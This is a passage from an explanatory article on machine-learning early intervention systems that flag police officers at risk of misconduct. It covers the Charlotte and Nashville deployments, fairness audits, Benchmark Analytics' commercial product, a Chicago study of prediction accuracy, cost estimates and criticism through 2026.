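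The group hoped that even supervisors who disliked the system would use it, because their feedback would reduce the false alarms they had to deal with. But the rule would also give more influence to a supervisor who dismissed every flag without reading it. At a precision of 28 percent, 72 of every 100 flagged officers have no incident, so most of those dismissals would be right. The rule also helps little when a supervisor agrees with a flag, intervenes and nothing happens, because nobody can tell whether the intervention was needed. The group guessed that supervisors would do better than the model at the very top and bottom of the list and worse in the middle.

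Both departments also had to decide who was in charge of the system. Without someone in charge, a system can stop working unnoticed, which Naveed and colleagues say had happened before. In Charlotte and Nashville, IT staff ran the software on the departments' own servers, and professional standards or human resources staff monitored the results and asked for improvements. The departments required supervisors to review flags and give feedback. The Chicago group provided technical support but was not responsible for either system.

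### The captain's list in Charlotte

Charlotte runs its model every day, while Nashville started by running its model every couple of months. Daily predictions let a department act sooner, but they could repeatedly flag the same officer for the same reason. The group therefore changed the code to exclude officers who had already received a review or an intervention.

Each month Captain Mark Santaniello of CMPD received a list of the officers in the top 5 percent. "I apply some reason to it," Santaniello told Bloomberg News. He could dismiss a case or send an alert to the officer's direct supervisor, who assessed the officer and recommended what to do. The officer's chain of command had to approve the recommendation before the case went back to Santaniello to close.

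WSOC-TV reported that CMPD had flagged 27 officers between the November launch and about March 2018. Ten needed no intervention. The other 17 accounted for 15 cases of counselling, seven of extra training and one referral to an assistance programme, so some officers must have had more than one intervention. If the 27 were the alerts that Santaniello had sent on, the captain was dismissing most of the list, which covered the top 5 percent, or more than 90 officers, at any one time.

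In an example Santaniello gave, a review might find that an officer on the midnight shift also works more than 20 hours a week in off-duty jobs and may not be sleeping enough. A count of complaints would miss this kind of problem. The department might offer the officer financial planning rather than discipline.

CMPD also told reporters that three officers had been cited for termination since November and that, when investigators checked, the software had shown warning signs for all three. This is weak evidence because the check came afterwards, and officers facing dismissal often have a record of trouble that any system would pick up. The evidence would be stronger if CMPD had said that all three were already on the captain's list and had reported how many other officers showed the same signs.

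### What officers thought

The project nearly ended before it began because the White House press release did not make clear that the project was separate from the Police Data Initiative's plans to publish police data. Many Charlotte officers thought the researchers were going to publish their home addresses. They also worried that CMPD would send out their records without anonymizing them. Police Chief Magazine reported that the department withheld names, badge numbers, home addresses and military veteran status.

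CMPD's focus group included officers who had doubts about the project. Naveed and colleagues called their meeting with the group one of the best parts of the work, because it cleared up misunderstandings and built trust.

Charlotte's force is not unionised. In 2020 Mark Michalec, head of the local branch of the Fraternal Order of Police, a national officers' organisation, wrote to Bloomberg News that "the trust issue is always there" but that most officers were in favour of the system. CMPD had taken care not to present it as punishment, and it kept the names of flagged officers private.

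### The fairness audit

In 2018 the Chicago centre released Aequitas, free software for checking whether a model makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Saleiro and colleagues used it on the deployed police model to compare officers by gender, race and marital status.

They used two measures. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged officers who have no adverse incident, or one minus precision. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged officers who do have one. In the earlier example of an invented department of 100 officers, 14 of the 20 flagged officers had no incident, for a false discovery rate of 70 percent, and four of the 80 unflagged officers had one, for a false omission rate of 5 percent.

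Aequitas divides each group's rate by that of a reference group. Under one common rule, the model passes if the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.25. Suppose men are the reference group and 5 percent of unflagged men have an incident. The model passes if the rate for unflagged women is 6 percent, a ratio of 1.2, but fails if it is 7 percent, a ratio of 1.4.

The audit found bias in all three characteristics:

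| Group | Flags more often wrong | Unflagged officers more often have an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Divorced officers | Yes | Slightly |
| African American officers | Yes, to a lesser extent | Slightly |
| Female officers | No bias reported | Slightly |
| Officers of unknown race | No bias reported | Slightly |

Both kinds of error were more common for divorced and African American officers, so the model was worse at telling who was at risk in those groups, and moving the cut-off would not fix that. However, such rates can be based on very small numbers. If a list of 100 includes ten divorced officers, a single incident changes their false discovery rate by ten percentage points.

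Which error matters more depends on what follows a flag. If a flag leads only to help, the false omission rate matters most, because an officer flagged by mistake loses little, while one missed by mistake goes without support and may harm someone. If a flag leads to punishment, the false discovery rate matters more, because a group with a high rate suffers more undeserved harm. Saleiro and colleagues looked at both rates for the police model, which seems right because CMPD meant its flags as support, but Charlotte's officers had resented the old system's flags as accusations, and a captain's review of an officer's record is not clearly a benefit.

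Like the earlier accuracy tests, the audit could not detect bias in the internal affairs rulings. Saleiro and colleagues concluded that in most of their projects the methods already in use were much more biased than the new models. They described such comparisons for projects on reoffending and HIV care, but not for Charlotte's thresholds. Their police results end with a fivefold disparity for young people and a twofold one for African Americans. Both figures and their underlying percentages are identical to those in the reoffending project, so they are probably a copying error.

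### Explaining a flag

After moving to Carnegie Mellon University, Ghani kept using the police system as an example in his research. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020), which he co-wrote with Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and others, used it to illustrate five purposes for explaining a model's predictions.

Explanations can help developers find mistakes in a model. Internal affairs often rules on an incident long after it happens, and a model trained on the complete file might learn from the ruling it is supposed to predict. If an explanation listed the status of a case as an important factor, the developers would know that something had gone wrong. Explanations can also help a police chief decide whether to adopt a model, and help internal affairs decide whether to believe a particular flag.

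A fourth purpose of explanations is to help supervisors choose what to do. If an officer ranks high for risk because of a run of stressful calls, a supervisor might assign quieter ones for a while. Amarasinghe and colleagues caution that such explanations are not truly causal.

The last is to let flagged officers correct errors in their records or take steps to lower their own risk. Nashville had already taken a step towards this by sending officers letters that listed the factors behind their scores. But it again raises the group's earlier concern about gaming, since an officer who learns that reported uses of force have raised a score can report fewer of them.

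## Commercial licensing, later evidence and criticism, 2018 to 2026

The researchers first tried to sell the system themselves through Flag Analytics, a company they founded in 2016. That June it received money from a University of Chicago start-up programme. In 2018 the university licensed the technology to another Chicago firm, Benchmark Analytics. Benchmark's co-founder and chief executive, Ron Huberman, had been a Chicago police officer and later ran the city's transit authority and public schools.

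### From open code to a commercial product

Ghani helped arrange the licence, according to *UChicago Alums, Researchers Develop Evidence-Based Police Force Management and Early Intervention System*, an article from the Polsky Center, the university's entrepreneurship office. The university also became a part owner of Benchmark, Chicago Booth Review reported.

Charlotte had its own data warehouse and technical staff, but most departments have neither. Huberman said a typical department kept its officers' records across four to 17 separate systems. Benchmark therefore sells the Benchmark Management System, which gathers those records in one place, and First Sign, which uses them to score officers. In 2018, Nashville signed a three-year contract for $455,000.

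Benchmark changed the group's open-source model and keeps the changes secret. The accuracy figures from Charlotte are therefore for a different model from the one the company sells. In 2020 Benchmark told Bloomberg News that it planned to release data showing how well its product worked.

Ghani had no part in those changes and objected to the way the company used the group's name. He told Bloomberg News that Benchmark did not claim to be running the group's software: "they're saying it's based on our software, which I'm very uncomfortable with". His objection is reasonable, because a buyer might take the Chicago research as evidence for First Sign, although the researchers had never tested it.

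Some of the changes appear in a patent that the company filed in December 2020, Benchmark Solutions' *Systems and methods for identifying an officer at risk*. Before scoring anyone, the system estimates what would be normal for an officer with the same unit, area and hours. For arrests, the calculation is:

arrests = department average + unit effect + area effect + time effect + residual

The residual is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. If officers in the same circumstances average 40 arrests a year and one officer makes 60, that officer's residual is +20. The system can then do the same for uses of force, also accounting for the number of arrests. If similar officers with 60 arrests use force three times a year and this officer uses it seven times, the residual is +4. The model receives these residuals as features.

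This is a sensible way to avoid penalising busy officers, but it is less new than the company suggests. In the patent, the company says earlier machine-learning systems ignored how officers compare with their peers, but the Charlotte model already compared each officer with the average for the same division and beat. Benchmark's method can adjust for more factors at once. The company claims this predicts risk better, but the patent includes no results.

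Huberman said that 70 agencies had signed up by mid-2020. Three people who knew the company's operations told Bloomberg News that Nashville was easily its most advanced client, and that many others might never have good enough data for credible scores. Benchmark disputed this. In Evanston, Illinois, a client since 2018, the deputy chief said that the department was not yet using risk scores because it didn't have enough data.

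### Nashville's record and Ghani's verdict

Between 2016 and 2020 the Nashville system, first in the university's version and then in Benchmark's, flagged officers 367 times. About half of those officers received a complaint within the next year. MNPD eventually suspended almost 70 of them, and four were fired or resigned.

Bloomberg News gave no figure for officers whom the system had not flagged, so these numbers prove little. If 45 percent of Nashville's patrol officers received a complaint in an ordinary year, picking names from the patrol roster at random would have done almost as well, whereas the model predicted well if only 10 percent did. A complaint is also not a finding of fault, and supervisors who had received a letter about an officer may have watched that officer more closely and reported more.

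Nor do the figures show whether flagging helped anyone. That too would take a comparison, with similar officers whom the department left alone.

In 2020, Ghani said the technology improved on earlier systems but that its impact would be "modest at best", in Bloomberg News's paraphrase. He said the team had never managed to link its use directly to fewer complaints or less misconduct. "This is not the way to solve systemic issues in policing," he said.

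Huberman was much more optimistic. He attributed most police violence to a small number of "bad apples" and said the data made it possible to identify them beforehand. If that were right, a good model should be able to produce a short list of the officers who would commit most future misconduct.

### A larger test in Chicago

Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024) tested how short such a list could be in *Predicting Police Misconduct*. They worked at the University of Chicago Crime Lab, which was separate from Ghani's group and was helping the Chicago police build an early intervention system. Their data covered 2010 to 2018, with 12,000 to 13,000 officers each year and 113,768 yearly records in all.

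The researchers counted an officer as having on-duty misconduct if investigators upheld a complaint about conduct on the job, such as excessive force or an improper search, within the next two years. This applied to 1.9 percent of officers. The researchers made separate predictions for off-duty misconduct, which included any complaint about matters such as domestic incidents, drugs or fights, whether or not investigators upheld it. About 5 percent of officers had such a complaint.

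Their model used gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. They split the data by officer, not by date, and tested the model on officers it had not seen in training. The model could therefore learn from other officers' later years. Charlotte's temporal validation was closer to what a department would face in practice.

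The 1 percent of officers with the highest scores were 6.7 times as likely as the average officer to have on-duty misconduct, but only 12.3 percent of them did. Of about 120 officers in this group each year, some 105 had no upheld on-duty complaint in the following two years.

The top 5 percent, about 632 officers, included only 22 percent of those who went on to have on-duty misconduct. Even a perfect intervention for everyone on that list would have missed almost four-fifths of the officers with misconduct. Some officers are much riskier than others, but this is strong evidence against the idea that a few officers account for most misconduct.

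The researchers also compared their full model with simpler ways of choosing the same number of officers:

| How the top 5% were chosen | Recall, on-duty misconduct | Recall, off-duty misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 800 features | 22.2% | 19.1% |
| Model with 30 features | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| Most complaints in the past two years | 16.4% | 13.1% |
| At random | 5% | 5% |

For on-duty misconduct, 770 extra features added about one percentage point, which suggests that Charlotte's model may not have needed most of its 432 features. Counting complaints did worse than either model but more than three times as well as chance, while Charlotte's thresholds had barely beaten chance. So counting incidents may not have been the main weakness of the old systems. Chicago's count covered two years instead of 90 or 180 days, and it ranked officers instead of applying a fixed limit.

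The count included complaints that investigators had not upheld. When the researchers built models from complaint records alone, recall for on-duty misconduct was 16 percent with all complaints and 9 percent with only the upheld ones. Stoddard and colleagues concluded that a pattern of many events, even minor ones, indicates more risk than a single serious event. Departments therefore face a difficult choice, because an officer may reasonably object to a flag based on unproven accusations.

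### Unreliable data, busy officers and race

Investigators' rulings could be biased if well-connected officers escape findings of fault because of what Stoddard and colleagues call "clout". Biased rulings were also a worry in Charlotte.

Chicago provided an unusual chance to test how much poor rulings on complaints affect a model. The police began wearing body cameras in mid-2016, and in 2017 the city overhauled the agency that investigates many complaints. Investigators then upheld a much larger share of on-duty complaints, even as total complaints and uses of force fell. They were most likely getting better at confirming real misconduct. The researchers trained one model on the earlier rulings and another on the later ones, then used each to flag 247 officers from the 2017 records.

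Only 66 officers appeared on both lists, and 27 percent of them went on to have on-duty misconduct. The rate was 22 percent for officers flagged only by the later model. For those flagged only by the earlier model, it was 6 percent, still twice the average for that period. Across all the officers each model flagged, precision was about 12 percent for the earlier model and about 24 percent for the later one.

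Stoddard and colleagues call the problem "a concern but not a fatal one". That seems fair, since a model built on poor records still did about four times as well as chance. But almost three-quarters of the names on its list were different, which matters a lot to the officers affected. The test also can't account for misconduct that nobody reported in either period.

Another objection is that "risk" only measures activity, because officers who make more arrests attract more complaints. To test this, the researchers estimated the risk score they would expect from each officer's unit, role and activity. They then made an adjusted list of the officers whose actual scores most exceeded the expected ones. Of the 632 officers on the original list, 456 were also on the adjusted one. Where the lists differed, the original was more accurate. Ten percent of the officers found only on the original list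 had later misconduct, compared with 6.3 percent of those found only on the adjusted list.

This answers the objection well for that model. The answer may not hold for a simple count of complaints, because the researchers found that a model predicting all on-duty complaints, instead of only upheld ones, was much more closely tied to activity. The result also casts some doubt on Benchmark's claim that adjusting for activity improves prediction, although Benchmark adjusts its model's input features and the Chicago team adjusted the final score.

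On race, the researchers left officers' race out of the models and compared the results for the 2 percent with the highest scores:

| | White officers | Black officers | Hispanic officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-duty: share flagged | 2.1% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| On-duty: precision | 10.5% | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Off-duty: share flagged | 1.4% | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| Off-duty: precision | 24.4% | 25.4% | 26.5% |

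The off-duty model flagged Black officers more than twice as often as white officers, but its flags were about equally accurate for both groups. Stoddard and colleagues treat this as passing a common test for bias. Still, people may be quicker to file off-duty complaints against Black officers. The researchers found no sign of this, as investigators upheld about 28 percent of such complaints against flagged Black officers and 29 percent against flagged white officers. This is weak reassurance because the investigators could share any bias the complainants had.

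The on-duty model had a different imbalance. Black officers had a higher rate of on-duty misconduct than white officers, 2.1 percent against 1.6 percent, but the model flagged fewer of them. These figures imply a recall of about 14 percent for white officers and 10 percent for Black officers. If a flag brings useful support, Black officers who needed it were less likely than white officers to get it.

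### Whether the interventions work

Stoddard and colleagues argued that prediction could pay for itself. They used a measure called the marginal value of public funds:

value = benefit to the public ÷ (cost of the system − savings to the government)

If a policy saves the government more than it costs, economists treat its value as infinite. The researchers estimated that a simple count of complaints would cost $500,000 to set up. If Chicago used it to choose 2 percent of its officers for training, they estimated that the city would save about $552,000 a year in investigations and lawsuits, enough to cover the setup cost within a year.

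Machine learning would save more, about $638,000 a year, but could cost up to $5 million to build. At that price, the extra savings of $86,000 a year would take about 52 years to cover the extra $4.5 million in building costs. The cost would be much easier to justify if several cities could share one model, as Benchmark originally planned. But it is still unclear whether a model trained in one city works well in another, and two people told Bloomberg News that Benchmark had undermined the plan by promising clients custom versions.

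All of these savings depend on assuming that the training cuts misconduct by 20 percent. They also come from comparing the chosen officers with the same number picked at random for the same training. The estimate therefore measures the value of choosing officers well and does not show whether the training is worth its cost.

The 20 percent figure comes from a 2023 trial by Dube, MacArthur and Shah. They taught officers to recognise that they might be misreading a situation and to look again before acting. Use of force fell by 22 percent, and officers made fewer discretionary arrests. This is encouraging, but much of the force that officers use breaks no rule, so a 22 percent fall in force need not mean a 20 percent fall in misconduct.

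An earlier trial gives more reason for caution. Owens, Weisburd and colleagues (2018) had supervisors talk with officers about the officers' decisions in a recent case. Use of force fell by as much as half over the next six weeks, but the researchers detected no change in complaints. Since the projected savings in Chicago come from fewer complaints and lawsuits, an intervention with that result might save much less. Arrests also fell by about a sixth, which may be good or bad depending on which arrests officers stopped making.

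Huberman acknowledged to the Polsky Center that there was almost no evidence about what would get a flagged officer back on track. Benchmark helped set up a research consortium to study the question, led by John Rappaport, a law professor at the University of Chicago. It also sells a programme called CARE that recommends interventions for each officer. The Polsky Center describes these interventions as "proven to be most effective", which is hard to reconcile with Huberman's statement.

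### The argument over principle

Civil rights groups have mostly opposed police use of prediction, but many made an exception for predictions about officers. In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and 16 other organisations said that police should be at least as eager to use new data methods to look for misconduct as to look for crime. They reasoned that misconduct follows consistent patterns, and that offering an officer more training does not endanger anyone's life.

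Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, welcomed the experiments but told Chicago Booth Review that officers deserved the same protection from unfair algorithms as the public. He wanted people to review the decisions, as Charlotte and Nashville already required. Such a review protects an officer only if the supervisor is willing to disagree with the model's output.

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, told Bloomberg News that enthusiasm for new tools rises after every controversy, but that the tools seldom make much difference: "There is a market for companies to sell the hope of police accountability". By 2020, neither Ghani's team nor Benchmark had shown that their systems reduced misconduct, which largely supports Ferguson's view but is not evidence that the systems can't reduce it.

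Sarah Brayne, who studies police technology at the University of Texas at Austin, asked who gets to see the scores. If an officer kills someone, the public may never learn that the department's model had ranked that officer among its ten highest risks. In Brayne's view, police who keep this information to themselves are still accountable only to themselves.

This conflicts with the purpose of the system, because officers would be less likely to see a flag as support if it could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But a department could publish how many officers it flagged, what it did about them and how they compared with other officers, without naming anyone. That would not fully satisfy Brayne, but it would answer the question that Nashville's totals leave open.

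### The systems in 2026

Chicago has had particular trouble getting a system running. In the 1990s its police tried one called Brainmaker, which did not last. The Crime Lab's version, the Officer Support System, began a gradual launch in September 2020. According to WTTW News' *Chicago Paid $2.7M for System Designed to Flag Officers With Multiple Complaints* (2026), the city could have extended it to the whole department in May 2021, but police leaders moved its intended staff to patrol during a rise in crime. The Crime Lab had built the system at no cost to the city, which has since scrapped it.

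In November 2024 Chicago hired Benchmark to build a replacement, and by June 2026 it had paid the company $2.7 million. City officials told WTTW News that they had no record of a competition for the contract, or of a decision to award it without one. A police official told the city council in May 2026 that the system was on track to launch by the end of June 2027. Before then, the department must train its supervisors and write a policy that the court's monitors approve.

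The new system will combine "advanced predictive analytics" with "predefined thresholds" for complaints and poor attendance, so Chicago will keep some thresholds. The department expects to flag about 4 percent of its 12,312 employees a year, or roughly 490 people. It expects them to account for about a quarter of all investigations, which would leave about three-quarters involving people the system had not flagged.

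Nashville remains a Benchmark client. Its council approved a new contract without competing bids in May 2024 (The Pamphleteer, *RS2024-415*, 2024), and an amendment was on the council's agenda for 1 September 2026 (The Pamphleteer, *RS2026-2241*, 2026). Both resolutions name the Benchmark Management System "among other things" but do not mention First Sign, so it is unclear whether Nashville still scores its officers.

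A 2024 Benchmark press release on Business Wire put the company's clients at about 2,200 police, sheriff and corrections agencies, but it is similarly unclear how many use the predictions, because an agency can buy the record-keeping software without using them. Albuquerque, Dallas and San Jose were using or testing First Sign in 2021. Berkeley's police proposed buying a Benchmark early intervention system in January 2025, according to the City of Berkeley's *Benchmark Analytics for Early Intervention System Platform* (2025). In Minneapolis, an earlier deal stalled in 2020. The city chose a company for its early intervention system in May 2024, according to Police Magazine's *Minneapolis to Implement Database to Identify Problems with Individual Officers* (2024), and Benchmark's website now lists the city as a client.

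The last clear evidence that Charlotte used the system is from 2020, when Captain Santaniello was still receiving the monthly list. Undated slides from the Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department describe the model as running daily, but the copy online from 2024 may be of an older presentation. Estella Patterson, who worked on the project as a captain and co-wrote the 2016 paper, has been chief since 1 December 2025, according to the department's *Our Organization*.
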